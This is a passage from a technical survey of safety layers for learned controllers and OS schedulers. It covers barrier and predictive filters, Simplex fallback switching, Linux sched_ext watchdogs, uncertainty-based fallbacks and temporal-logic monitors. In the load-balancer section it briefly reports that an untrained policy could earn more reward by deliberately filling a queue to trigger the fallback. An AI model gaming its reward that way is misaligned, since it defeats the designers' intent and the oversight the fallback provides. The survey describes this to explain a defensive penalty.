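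Suppose that the room is at 26 degrees, equipment adds 1.5 degrees per step, and cooling at rate $u$ removes $u$ degrees. The next temperature is $T + 1.5 - u$, so the next margin is $h - 1.5 + u$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$u \ge 1.5 - a\,h$$

With a margin of 1 and $a = 0.5$, the filter requires $u$ to be at least 1.0, although 0.5 would be enough to stay within the limit. A proposal of 0.7 would be safe in that step, since the room would reach only 26.8 degrees, but the filter still raises the cooling to 1.0. At the resulting 26.5 degrees, the filter requires at least 1.25, and this minimum keeps rising towards 1.5 as the room approaches the limit.

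If the model is exact and the cooler can deliver 1.5 whenever necessary, the override is needlessly conservative, because $a = 1$ would be just as safe. If the cooler can never deliver more than 1.2, no choice of $a$ helps, because the room needs 1.5 at 27 degrees. In that case $27 - T$ isn't a control barrier function, and the filter will eventually find no acceptable action.

A smaller $a$ is often described as more cautious, but it gives poor protection against a constant error in the model. Suppose that the equipment really adds 1.9 degrees per step and the policy always proposes too little cooling, so the filter sets the rate at every step. The margin then follows

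$$h_{\text{next}} = (1-a)\,h - 0.4$$

and settles at $-0.4/a$. With $a = 1$, the room exceeds the limit in the first step and stays at 27.4 degrees. With $a = 0.5$, it exceeds the limit one step later but settles at 27.8, because the same condition that slows the approach to the limit also slows the return from beyond it. A better remedy is to use the largest plausible heat in the condition, which becomes $u \ge 1.9 - a\,h$ and keeps the room safe. The price is more cooling than necessary whenever the real heat is lower.

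A smaller $a$ can help against brief dangers. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, put barrier filters on a learned policy for simulated model-car racing, on tracks with sharper corners than those in training. The policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with $a = 0.55$ or $a = 0.08$. Laps took 31.4 seconds with the stricter setting, $a = 0.08$, and 30.4 seconds with the looser one. They then lowered the tyre grip without changing the filter's model. With $a = 0.55$, the car crashed in 10 laps and ran out of time in two, while with $a = 0.08$ it completed all 60. Corners are short, so the extra clearance from the stricter filter could last all the way through them.

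Borquez and Fisac also varied $a$ during the lap according to how familiar the policy's sensor readings were. This filter completed every lap and was about half a second faster than the strict one on the low-grip track. However, familiarity does not directly measure grip. The method worked because the unfamiliar corners were also where low grip mattered. A slippery patch on a familiar straight would not have made the filter stricter.

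Requiring an action to meet the condition under several possible models also protects against lasting errors. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on simulated cruise control, in which a car had to stay at least 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the car ahead. The tests varied the car's weight, the slope of the road and the strength of the car's response to commands. In 74.4% of 2,400 episodes, a barrier filter with one model kept the required gap throughout. A filter that required an action to pass under eight models did so in 99.0%, and neither filter allowed a collision.

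The eight models included every combination of weight, slope and response that Zhou and colleagues tested, so the second figure is probably optimistic for a real road. A third filter used several models and a margin based on recent prediction errors. It was safe in 94.3% of episodes and changed the policy's action on 6.6% of steps, compared with 8.1% for the single-model filter. A better model can evidently make a filter safer while changing fewer of the policy's actions.

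Projection can also fail because of numerical errors. It places the system exactly on the boundary of what the condition allows, so a rounding error can put the next state just outside the safe set, where the solver may find no solution. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem repeatedly and needed a backup action. The cruise-control filters apply maximum braking in such cases, which is sensible, but the barrier proof doesn't cover it.

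Another drawback, which mainly affects training, is that different proposals can earn the same reward. In the cooling example, proposals of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 all become 1.0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

### Planning a way out

A filter can use a barrier function only if someone has found one, and finding one is often the hardest part. Suppose the cooler is now running at 0.7 and can increase its rate by at most 0.5 per step. The policy again proposes 0.7. The room reaches 26.8 degrees, the cooler can then deliver at most 1.2, and the room goes to 27.1. The proposal, harmless before, now makes a violation certain one step later. The formula $27 - T$ does not account for the current cooling rate, which now also affects safety.

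A predictive filter finds out by planning. It works as follows:

1. Predict the state that follows the proposed action.
2. Look for a sequence of later actions that breaks no limit and ends in a terminal safe set, where a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely.
3. If there is such a sequence, execute the proposal and store the sequence.
4. Otherwise, execute the next action of the sequence stored earlier.

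For the room, the terminal set could be any temperature up to 27 degrees with the cooler running at 1.5, which holds the temperature constant. A first action of 0.75 leads to 26.75 degrees. Cooling of 1.25 then brings the room to 27, and 1.5 keeps it there. Any first action below 0.75 fails. The predictive filter therefore requires less cooling than the barrier filter with $a = 0.5$, which would require 1.0, but it rejects actions that a check of only the next temperature would accept.

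The safety proof relies on the stored sequence. If the first proposal passes, the filter always has a complete plan that ends in the terminal set, and the simple controller can extend that plan forever. The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set, so if a vehicle's terminal set consists of standing still, the plan must cover at least its stopping time. The model must also be accurate, or the designer must allow for bounded errors at every planned step.

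Many predictive filters combine planning with projection by searching for the action closest to the proposed one that still has a safe continuation. This search can be slow, and the solver may miss safe routes around several obstacles. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses replacement instead. Its filter samples many continuations of the proposed action, concentrating on promising ones, and accepts the action if at least one is safe. If the filter misses a safe continuation, it may override the action unnecessarily, but this doesn't endanger the vehicle because the filter then follows its stored plan.

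Drawing more samples makes this less likely. If a random continuation has at least a 1% chance of being safe, the chance that 299 independent samples all fail is below 5%. Park and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to bound how restrictive their filter is. But the bound only concerns continuations that the sampler is likely to produce, and a safe route through a narrow gap may have almost no chance of being sampled.

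Reachability filters do the planning in advance for every state. They compute a value $V(x)$, the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible from state $x$ onwards:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}})\Big\}$$

If disturbances are possible, the calculation also assumes the worst one at each step. A state is safe if its value is at least zero. For the room, the state at 26.8 degrees with the cooler at 0.7 has a value of −0.1, and the state at 26.75 degrees with the cooler at 0.75 has a value of 0. The filter only has to look up the value of the state that a proposed action leads to.

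This is the continuous counterpart of deleting unsafe states from a table, and the computation it needs also grows exponentially, in this case with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables, though systems with special structure can go further. A technique that needs less computation represents sets of states as simple geometric shapes. The layer computes a shape that encloses every state that could follow the proposed action, and accepts the action if the whole shape fits inside the safe set. Because the shape may include states that can't occur, the layer sometimes rejects safe actions.

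### What the comparisons found

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods with the same safe set, so only the way of changing the action differed. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated drone in position against random disturbances. The drone moved in a vertical plane and had six state variables. They trained policies with five algorithms, ten times each.

The table shows average rewards on the drone task for three of the algorithms; values closer to zero are better. TD3 is a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. The percentages are override rates, which masking doesn't have in the same sense.

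| Algorithm | No layer | Random replacement | Fallback | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

No policy with a safety layer broke a limit. Without one, both sets of policies with continuous actions had violation rates of about 95%, while the discrete PPO policies had none in these final tests. The layers also greatly improved performance for continuous actions. Every layer lowered the average reward for discrete PPO, though random replacement lowered it only slightly.

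Krasowski and colleagues found that random replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms, but masking did best with TD3 and a fallback did best with continuous PPO. With discrete PPO, rewards varied so much between test episodes that the smaller differences between methods mean little. These results don't support a general ranking of the methods, especially since both tasks only involve keeping a system stable.

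The high override rates for projection are more consistent. With SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, the rate was 52% for projection and 5% for random replacement. The cooling example suggests why. If the policy keeps proposing 0.7, projection raises the cooling only as far as the boundary, so the next proposal also fails. A random rate between 1 and 4 averages 2.5, which cools the room to 25 degrees, so the next proposal of 0.7 passes. In this example, random replacement overrides the policy about half as often, but each change is much larger.

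Masking may have done badly in part because Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a simple version for continuous actions. It rescales the whole range of actions to fit the safe range, and works only if both ranges have the same centre. If the cooler's range is 0 to 4 and the safe range is 1 to 3, a proposal of $u$ becomes $1 + u/2$. An unsafe proposal of 0.7 becomes 1.35, but 3, which was already safe, also changes, to 2.5.

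Masks did better in a later comparison, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), which tested three masks for continuous actions. On a task of moving to a goal, where about 70% of the action range was permitted on average, policies learned significantly faster with any of the masks than without one. Replacement did significantly worse than masking on that task, and it also did worse on a task with a power limit. On a drone task similar to Krasowski and colleagues', replacement did as well as the best masks. The paper concludes that masking tends to do better when the permitted set isn't too small.

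Other tests gave different results. In an energy management test by Ceusters and colleagues, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, a fallback outperformed random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues' practical advice is easier to defend than any ranking of the methods. They recommend masks for short lists of actions, where masks are easy to build. For continuous actions, they prefer replacement and would use projection mainly where engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

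### Minimising the total correction

Projection makes the smallest possible change at each step, but the changes may still add up to more than necessary. Suppose a drone has to move 4 units sideways before it reaches an obstacle, and the penalty for each correction is its square. A single correction at the last step has a penalty of $4^2 = 16$, while four early corrections of 1 unit each have a total penalty of 4. An ordinary barrier filter makes the single late correction, because the early commands still pass its test.

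Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network $W(x)$ to estimate the total cost of all corrections still to come from state $x$. With $\pi(x)$ for the proposed action, the filter calculates how wasteful an action $u$ would be:

$$r = \lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 + W(x_{\text{next}}) - W(x)$$

If the estimates were perfect, the best action would have $r = 0$, because the correction made now would reduce the later cost by the same amount. The filter searches for an action close to the proposal, with a penalty on high $r$ and the barrier condition as a hard constraint. Errors in the network can therefore make the corrections larger than necessary but can't break the safety guarantee, as long as the barrier function and the model of the drone are correct.

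Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the first command passed the barrier test, so the ordinary filter did not change it, although $r$ was 2.04. The new filter made a correction with a cost of 0.72, which brought $r$ down to 0.014. Over the whole run, the new filter reduced the total cost from 218 to 94 and increased the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle from 6 to 22 centimetres. An override by this kind of filter therefore doesn't imply that the proposed action was unsafe.

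The table gives averages over 100 starting positions. The predictive filter in the comparison plans 15 steps ahead and minimises the total correction over those steps.

| Filter | Total cost of corrections | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive filter | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The drone reached its goal safely in every run. Autenrieb and colleagues' filter achieved a lower control cost than the ordinary one from all 100 starting positions, and two more networks trained from different random starting values gave almost the same average reduction. Explicit planning still produced smaller corrections but took 25 milliseconds per decision, so the learned estimate is mainly useful when that is too slow.

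The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and the commands came from a hand-written controller instead of a learned policy. The choice of controller matters more for reinforcement learning because the network estimates future corrections for one particular controller, so each update to a policy during training would make its estimates less accurate. The filter would remain safe, but it could start making early corrections that the updated policy no longer needs.

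## Handing control to a trusted policy

A safety layer can suspend the learned policy and let a fallback policy run the system for a while. Masking, replacement and projection instead correct a single action, and the learned policy still chooses the next one. With a fallback policy, the designer doesn't have to classify individual actions as safe or unsafe, but does need a fallback that works and a way to tell which states it works from.

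### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system. It combines an untrusted controller, which usually performs better, with a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify. A switching rule selects which controller is in charge based on the recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can meet the requirement indefinitely.

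The recovery region is usually smaller than the largest safe set, because it depends on what one particular controller would do. In the example of three queues whose counters may not exceed 3, the state (1, 0, 3) is safe because the server can serve C next. But a fallback that rotates through the queues starting with A would let C's counter reach 4, so (1, 0, 3) is outside that fallback's recovery region.

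The switch must also happen early enough. Suppose an online service must never have more than 1,000 requests waiting, and a learned policy decides how many servers to run. In the worst case, the backlog grows by 100 requests per second. The trusted policy starts every server, which takes four seconds, and the backlog then shrinks by 50 per second. If the trusted policy takes over at a backlog of $b$, the backlog peaks at no more than $b + 400$, so the recovery region is every backlog up to 600.

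A rule that switched only when the backlog passed 600 would be too late. If the rule runs once a second, the backlog can grow by 100 between checks, so the learned policy may stay in charge only if

$$b + 100 \le 600$$

The trusted policy therefore takes over whenever a check finds more than 500 requests waiting. In general, the learned policy may continue only if every state it could reach before the next check is in the recovery region. The requirement then holds whatever the learned policy does, because the trusted policy always takes over in a state from which it can recover. The drawback is that the learned policy can use only about half of the permitted backlog. More frequent checks would raise the threshold from 500 towards 600, and faster server starts would raise both numbers.

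### When to hand control back

By the same argument, the learned policy could safely resume as soon as the backlog fell to 500. If the policy still behaved as badly as possible, the backlog would reach 600 one second later and the trusted policy would take over again. The backlog would then rise to 1,000 over the next four seconds and take ten more to fall back to 500, so the servers would start and stop every 15 seconds.

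Designers avoid this with hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. If the trusted policy kept control until the backlog was empty, the same bad policy would trigger a takeover every 30 seconds instead of every 15. In this example, hysteresis reduces wear and wasted work but isn't needed to satisfy the hard constraint. It can be needed for safety in physical systems, where switching rapidly between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable on its own.

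A minimum time between switches has a similar effect. *Mixture-of-Schedulers* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained model that classifies a Linux computer's workload and chooses among existing schedulers. The program combines the model's recent classifications, giving the latest the most weight, so that a brief fluctuation doesn't cause a switch. It also enforces a cooldown period after each switch.

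Neither method shows that the learned policy has improved. A short queue under the trusted policy is evidence only about the trusted policy. If a fault in the network caused the takeover, that fault will remain when the queue is empty. The InnoCube satellite's Safety Cage left the decision to an operator, which is reasonable when takeovers are rare and someone has time to investigate. When takeovers are frequent, the learned policy could first run in shadow mode so engineers can inspect its decisions before it resumes control.

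### How Linux guards its schedulers

Linux has a widely available mechanism of this kind. Its sched_ext framework lets an administrator replace the default scheduler with a custom program while the machine is running. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* promises that the system keeps its integrity whatever the custom program does. Five protections apply in turn:

1. Before loading the program, the kernel's verifier analyses its code and rejects unsafe operations, such as using a variable that may have no value yet.
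2. When a task wakes up, the program suggests a CPU for it. The kernel ignores an invalid suggestion, such as a CPU on which the task may not run, and picks another. This is ordinary replacement of a single action.
3. A watchdog looks for tasks that are ready to run but have waited too long.
4. If the watchdog finds one, or the kernel detects an internal error, the kernel stops the custom scheduler and returns all its tasks to the default one. An operator can trigger the same return with a key combination.
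5. Event counters record, among other things, how often the kernel replaced an unusable CPU choice, how often it entered its emergency "bypass mode", and how long it stayed there.

In bypass mode, the kernel ignores the custom scheduling rules and gives each task turns of 5 milliseconds by default. The kernel also uses this mode while loading or unloading a scheduler, so bypass mode isn't always a sign of a fault. Once the kernel has stopped a custom scheduler, that scheduler doesn't regain control until a person or program loads it again.

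The verifier doesn't check whether the scheduling makes sense. In *Implement runnable task stall watchdog*, Vernet (2022) describes failing to run a ready task as the most common and critical way for a custom scheduler to misbehave. To test the watchdog, Vernet gave an example scheduler an option to ignore every $n$-th task. The verifier accepts this scheduler because ignoring a task is a legal operation.

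Vernet's watchdog records when each task becomes ready and periodically scans the tasks still waiting. The timeout was 30 seconds by default, and a scheduler could shorten it but not lengthen it. The January 2026 copy of Heo's kernel source file *BPF extensible scheduler class* still had the 30-second maximum. A patch from March 2026, *Make watchdog sub-sched aware*, gave each scheduler its own timeout because one machine may soon run several custom schedulers at once. According to Heo and Vernet's main source file for sched_ext, the scan runs at intervals of half the shortest timeout.

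A stall can last longer than the timeout because the watchdog only scans for stalled tasks periodically. With a single scheduler and a 30-second timeout, the scan runs every 15 seconds, so it may not detect a stalled task for almost 45 seconds. In Vernet's sample log, the timeout was 5 seconds and the watchdog reported a task that had waited 6.478 seconds. The watchdog itself could get stuck, so the kernel's regular timer checks that it is still running.

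Unlike the Simplex switching rule, the watchdog acts only after something has gone wrong. This is enough to stop a faulty scheduler from freezing the machine permanently, but it doesn't help a task with a one-second deadline. The watchdog also triggers on long waits whatever their cause, so on a badly overloaded machine it could stop a sensible scheduler that runs each task to completion.

The same protections cover every custom scheduler, learned or not. *MorphSched* (2026) uses language models to write complete scheduler programs, then tests and revises them. The programs beat the default scheduler in all 120 tested combinations of machine and workload, by 26.5% on average. They may contain no trained network, but the kernel guards them the same way it guards Aegis, which also runs on sched_ext.

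Aegis, by Mao, Ujcich and Ma, puts the code that evaluates the scheduler's network in the verified program but stores the network's parameters separately, as data. Training can therefore change the parameters while the scheduler is running, without another verification. The code remains safe to execute, but the verifier does not check whether the new parameters lead to good decisions. If the new parameters caused the scheduler to put every task in the unrestricted queue and the log lost half its events, no task would stall, so the kernel would not intervene.

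The learned schedulers in *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* also run on sched_ext. One policy assigns arriving tasks to processor cores in batches, and a slower one adjusts how long tasks run before being interrupted and moves waiting tasks between cores. The tasks are cloud functions that often finish within milliseconds or seconds. A scheduler could delay every one by ten seconds without reaching the default timeout, so an operator who promises fast responses needs a separate check.

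### Training wheels for a load balancer

An early experiment with learned policies in computer systems used a switching rule closer to the service's actual requirement. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) simulated a load balancer that distributed requests among ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the learned policy chose a server and how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another one. Duplicates help when a server is slow, but too many overload the system.

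The policy continued to train while it handled requests, so it was bound to make mistakes. If any queue reached 100 requests, a fallback took over and sent one copy of each new request to the server with the shortest queue. It kept control until every queue was empty. Without this hysteresis, control could have returned to the policy at 99 requests and switched back to the fallback after one more arrival.

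Hongzi Mao and colleagues called the arrangement "training wheels". They also penalised the policy for time spent under the fallback. Without the penalty, an untrained policy could get more reward by filling a queue to trigger the fallback, which did better than the policy's own random choices.

They then changed the workload three times without warning, by altering the mix of request sizes, doubling the arrival rate and shuffling the servers' speeds. Each change soon triggered the fallback. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds, and the policy gradually adapted. By the end of the first and third workloads, its response times were 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule. When a policy trained without the fallback, its queues were growing without limit within the first 1% of the experiment.

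The paper's claim that the learned policy "never performs worse" than the fallback is too strong. The fallback started only once a queue reached 100, so requests already in that queue had to wait. During early training, response times occasionally exceeded 100 milliseconds even with the fallback. The experiment did show that a simple rule could keep online training from collapsing, at least in a simulator with ten servers.

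The threshold of 100 was also a practical choice rather than one derived from a recovery region. Hongzi Mao and colleagues used queue length as a proxy for whether requests were arriving faster than the servers could handle them. Their theory does include "doomed states", the states outside the largest safe set. For an untrusted policy, a good threshold has to trigger the fallback before the system enters one.

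### Rejecting uncertain predictions

A rule based on queue length reacts to trouble that has already started. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how uncertain each prediction is and ignores the prediction if the uncertainty is above a threshold. Unlike operating-system guardrails, this method doesn't require anyone to specify which system states are unsafe. The paper tests it on three tasks with very different time limits.

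| Task | Time available | Measure of uncertainty | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting memory traffic in a planned server | Minutes | Spread of repeated predictions | A simulator or an engineer |
| Allocating processors to an online service | Milliseconds | Past errors in similar situations | A rule based on processor use |
| Choosing a storage drive for each request | Microseconds | Distance from the average training input | Send the request to both drives |

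The first task used 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6–8.5% on those types but 56–94% on a fifth type, Amber. Gohil and colleagues then trained a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Each run samples from these distributions, so the spread of predictions over repeated runs measures uncertainty.

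On familiar servers, the Bayesian network's error was 8.7% and its uncertainty was 1.2 gigabytes per second (GB/s). On Amber, a new server type, the error rose to 47.7% and the uncertainty to 15.6 GB/s. In a second test, the network was trained on only two server types. Its errors on two new types were 12.8% and 11.8%, with uncertainties of 1.9 and 3.4 GB/s. The uncertainty could therefore be used to distinguish new server types on which the network was useful from one on which it wasn't. But the network failed badly only on Amber, so these results give little evidence about where to set the threshold.

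The second task used Sinan, an existing learned system that allocates processors among the parts of an online service once a second. In tests with a simulated social network, Sinan missed almost no response-time targets with up to 150 users, the range it had trained on. It missed 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. Gohil and colleagues kept Sinan's trained model as it was and added a check based on conformal prediction:

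1. Record the model's errors in 3,850 past situations.
2. For a new situation, give more weight to errors from similar ones.
3. Find the error $q$ that 90% of the weighted past errors don't exceed, and treat the prediction $\hat{y}$ as the interval from $\hat{y} - q$ to $\hat{y} + q$.
4. If this uncertainty is more than 15% of the predicted response time, use an ordinary autoscaling rule instead.

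The autoscaling rule runs at the same time as the model, so its answer is ready if the check rejects the prediction. The check reduced missed targets by 2–11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16% but required replacing Sinan's model. A more cautious autoscaling rule missed the fewest targets but used up to three times as much processor capacity.

Standard conformal prediction guarantees that a 90% interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A load far above the training range breaks that assumption. Giving more weight to similar recorded situations helps but doesn't restore the guarantee. The evidence that the check works under heavy load therefore comes from the experiment, and the remaining missed targets show that the check doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

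A model's uncertainty also doesn't measure danger, since a model can be uncertain about a harmless choice or confidently wrong about a harmful one. An uncertainty check can detect unfamiliar conditions before a queue builds up, but a Simplex rule is still necessary if the queue must never exceed a limit. The check and the rule are easy to combine because the check can only add switches to the fallback.

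For the storage task, a decision had to take only a few microseconds. The Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, whereas measuring the distance from the average training input took 7. Gohil and colleagues flagged requests whose distance exceeded that of 90% of the training data, sent them to both drives and used the first response. One distance measure flagged 5.2% of requests and reduced the slowest 0.1% of response times by 56% and the average response time by 12%. Another flagged 17.3% of requests and reduced the slowest times by 57% and the average by 18%.

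### A limit on how much worse the result can be

None of these designs limits how much performance an operator loses by trusting a bad policy. Learning-augmented algorithms can provide such a limit, measured against what the trusted algorithm would have achieved alone. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proved one of the simplest results in 2018, for jobs that are all waiting at the start and share one processor.

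The cost of a schedule is the sum of the jobs' completion times. Let $C_L$ be the cost under the learned scheduler alone and $C_T$ the cost under the trusted one. The combined scheduler gives a share $\lambda$ of the processor to the learned scheduler's choices and the remaining $1-\lambda$ to the trusted scheduler's. Its cost $C$ satisfies

$$C \le \min\left\{\frac{C_L}{\lambda},\ \frac{C_T}{1-\lambda}\right\}$$

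The proof has three steps:

1. On a processor that ran at only $1-\lambda$ of full speed, the trusted scheduler would take $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as long to finish each job, so its cost would be $C_T/(1-\lambda)$.
2. In the combined scheduler, the learned part also does some of the work. This only makes the remaining jobs shorter, which can't raise the trusted scheduler's cost if the scheduler is monotonic.
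3. The same reasoning applies to the learned scheduler with its share $\lambda$.

A scheduler is monotonic if shortening some jobs never worsens its objective value. Round robin, which divides the processor equally among unfinished jobs, is monotonic, and so is running jobs in a fixed order.

Suppose there are nine one-minute jobs and one 100-minute job. The learned scheduler runs the jobs from shortest to longest predicted length, while the trusted one uses round robin. If the predictions are right, the short jobs finish after 1, 2, ..., 9 minutes and the long one after 109, so the completion times add up to 154 minutes. If the predictions put the long job first, the total is 1,045 minutes. Under round robin, each short job finishes after 10 minutes and the long one after 109, for a total of 199 minutes.

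The table shows the cost for several values of $\lambda$, with the theorem's limit in brackets.

| Learned scheduler's share ($\lambda$) | Right predictions | Long job predicted shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 199 | 199 |
| 50% | 169 (308) | 289 (398) |
| 80% | 159 (193) | 559 (995) |
| 100% | 154 | 1,045 |

With equal shares, the combined scheduler gets two-thirds of the possible benefit from good predictions and never takes more than twice as long as round robin. Raising the learned share to 80% saves only 10 more minutes when the predictions are right but adds 270 when they are wrong. The best share depends on how often the predictions are wrong, but the limit holds even if nobody knows how often they are wrong.

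For round robin, the argument also applies to each job separately. Every short job would finish by minute 10 under round robin, so with equal shares it finishes by minute 20. The scheduler therefore meets a 20-minute deadline as a hard constraint, but it could miss a 15-minute deadline that round robin would meet. A limit on how much worse the scheduler can do than the trusted policy protects a hard constraint only when the trusted policy has enough time or capacity to spare.

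The theorem assumes that interrupting a job has no overhead and that no new jobs arrive. If jobs kept arriving and needed 70% of the processor's capacity, half a processor running round robin would keep falling further behind, and the proof would no longer give a factor of two. Other problems need different algorithms, which give different factors. *Online Capacity Scaling Augmented With Unreliable Machine Learning Predictions* (2021), for example, applies the approach to choosing how many servers a data centre should run.

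### When the fallback fails

A fallback takes over when something has already gone wrong, so good performance in normal conditions is weak evidence that it will work. *Avoid live-locking bypass mode switching* (Heo, 2024) reports that a badly behaved scheduler on machines with 224 logical CPUs could delay the switch to bypass mode, the fallback in sched_ext, by tens of seconds. The CPUs were competing for access to the same queue, and the kernel had to move the tasks out of that queue to complete the switch. Heo added short delays to reduce the competition.

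A year later, Heo (2025), in *Improve bypass mode scalability*, described a case in which the switch might never finish. Bypass mode kept tasks in queues that many CPUs shared. If thousands of tasks could each run on only a few CPUs, every CPU had to search long lists of tasks it couldn't run. Heo gave each CPU its own queue, but then a bad scheduler could put almost every task on one CPU just before the switch, and that CPU could not clear its queue in a reasonable time. Bypass mode therefore also needed a program to spread the tasks out again.

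Heo tested the changes on a machine with 192 CPUs and about 20,000 tasks ready to run. With every task on one CPU, stopping the custom scheduler had previously left tasks hanging, but with the changes it took about a second. The merge record for Linux 6.19 lists the new load balancer for bypass mode and the deliberately bad scheduler from the test, which developers can use to check that the fallback still works.

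In Simplex terms, the custom scheduler left the queues in a state outside the fallback's recovery region, which nobody had calculated in advance. Tests had covered the default scheduler well but not the switch to it. Designers who can't calculate a recovery region can at least start the fallback from the worst states they can create, as Heo did.

Even a correct fallback may be unable to recover. The shortest-queue rule in the load-balancer experiment drains the queues only if requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can process them. Above that rate, no way of distributing requests will drain the queues.

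Falling back can also increase the load. Sending a storage request to both drives adds at most 5% more work when the check flags 5% of requests. If the workload changed so much that the check flagged every request, the work could nearly double. Two drives that were each 60% busy would then each need up to 120% of their capacity, unless the system cancelled most duplicates before the drives processed them. A poor setting can also make the check flag too many requests. When Gohil and colleagues tried conformal prediction with about 100 recorded samples, it flagged 99.84% of storage requests.

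The danger is greater when many machines use the same learned policy. Suppose 100 services share a cluster with 50% more capacity than they normally use, and each needs three times its usual capacity in fallback. The cluster can support 25 services in fallback at once. If each service spent 5% of its time in fallback, independently of the others, the chance that more than 25 would be in fallback at any moment would be less than one in a billion. But if they all use the same model and meet the same surge in traffic, they may all switch together and need three times the normal capacity.

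Heo's tests cover only single machines, so they don't address this problem. The cluster experiment gives some reason for concern, because the rise in users that made Sinan's predictions unreliable also reduced spare capacity. However, the autoscaling rule that Gohil and colleagues chose used about as much processor capacity as Sinan. A simultaneous switch to it would therefore be much less dangerous than a switch to the cautious rule, which used up to three times as much.

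The load balancer's fallback also reduces the load when queues are long, because it stops sending duplicates. If a fallback needs more capacity than the learned policy, the operator has to reserve enough for every machine that might switch at once, or decide in advance which work to refuse.

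## Specifying and verifying the rules

The load balancer's fallback took over when a queue reached 100 requests, and the Linux watchdog reacts to waits of 30 seconds. Both thresholds are meant to keep work from waiting too long, but neither defines "too long" for a particular task. Verification requires a definition, because a program can only check a condition with a single meaning.

### From a sentence to a formula

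*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attempts to define one rule as "No ready task should be starved for more than 100ms." Two engineers could still implement this rule differently, even though it sounds exact.

They would have to agree on which tasks are ready. A task that is waiting for a disk isn't ready, because it couldn't use the processor. Caps are a harder case. Suppose an operator limits a customer's task to 10 ms of processor time in every 200 ms. Once the task has used its 10 ms, the cap stops it for up to 190 ms, even though it could otherwise run. If the task counts as ready during that time, the cap itself causes violations.

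The engineers also have to decide when the 100 ms start, because a task may wait several times before it finishes. If the limit applies to each wait separately, a task can run for 1 ms, wait for 99 ms and repeat this forever. It then gets 1% of the processor, and a computation that needs one second takes 100 seconds without violating the limit.

The choice of clock also matters. If a laptop sleeps for an hour with tasks in its queue, a clock that keeps running will count that hour as waiting time, and every task will appear to have starved. Finally, the rule needs exceptions for cases such as a user killing a task while it waits. Each exception has to be an event that a program can observe, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any violation.

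Suppose the engineers apply the limit to each wait, stop the clock while the machine sleeps, leave out capped tasks and excuse killed ones. For task $i$, let $b_i$ mean that it becomes ready, $r_i$ that it runs, and $k_i$ that someone kills it. With a time bound added to the "eventually" operator of temporal logic, the rule for every task is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(b_i \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 100\,\text{ms}}\,(r_i \vee k_i)\big)$$

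Under this rule, every task must run or be killed within 100 ms of becoming ready. Without the bound on $\mathbf{F}$, the rule would permit any finite wait.

A program can check an equivalent rule more easily. If $c_i$ is the length of the task's current wait, and zero when it isn't waiting, the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(c_i \le 100\,\text{ms})$$

This version also gives a margin. So and colleagues score a run by how well it satisfies a formula. For an "always" formula, the score is the smallest margin at any time in the run. With a limit of 100 ms, the score is 10 if the longest wait in a day's log is 90 ms, and −30 if it is 130 ms. An operator can use a falling score as a warning before the first violation.

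### The rule as a runtime monitor

Linux has a small monitor for almost the same rule. Monaco's *Monitor stall* describes it as an automaton that tracks each task and has a clock.

| Event | The task's new state | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The task wakes up | Waiting | Restarts |
| Another wake-up arrives while it waits | Waiting | Continues |
| The kernel gives it the processor | Running | Not checked |
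| The kernel interrupts it to run another task | Waiting | Restarts |
| The task stops to wait for something else | Not ready | Not checked |

While the task is waiting, the clock must stay below a threshold that the operator sets. The clock restarts after an interruption, so the monitor accepts the task that gets only 1% of the processor. It doesn't restart after a repeated wake-up. If it did, a program could hide a task's starvation by waking it again and again.

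The threshold is a number of jiffies, which are ticks of the kernel's clock. On a kernel with 250 ticks per second, 100 ms is 25 ticks. Most waits start between two ticks, so the 25th tick comes 96 to 100 ms after the wait starts, and the monitor can report a wait of 97 ms as a violation.

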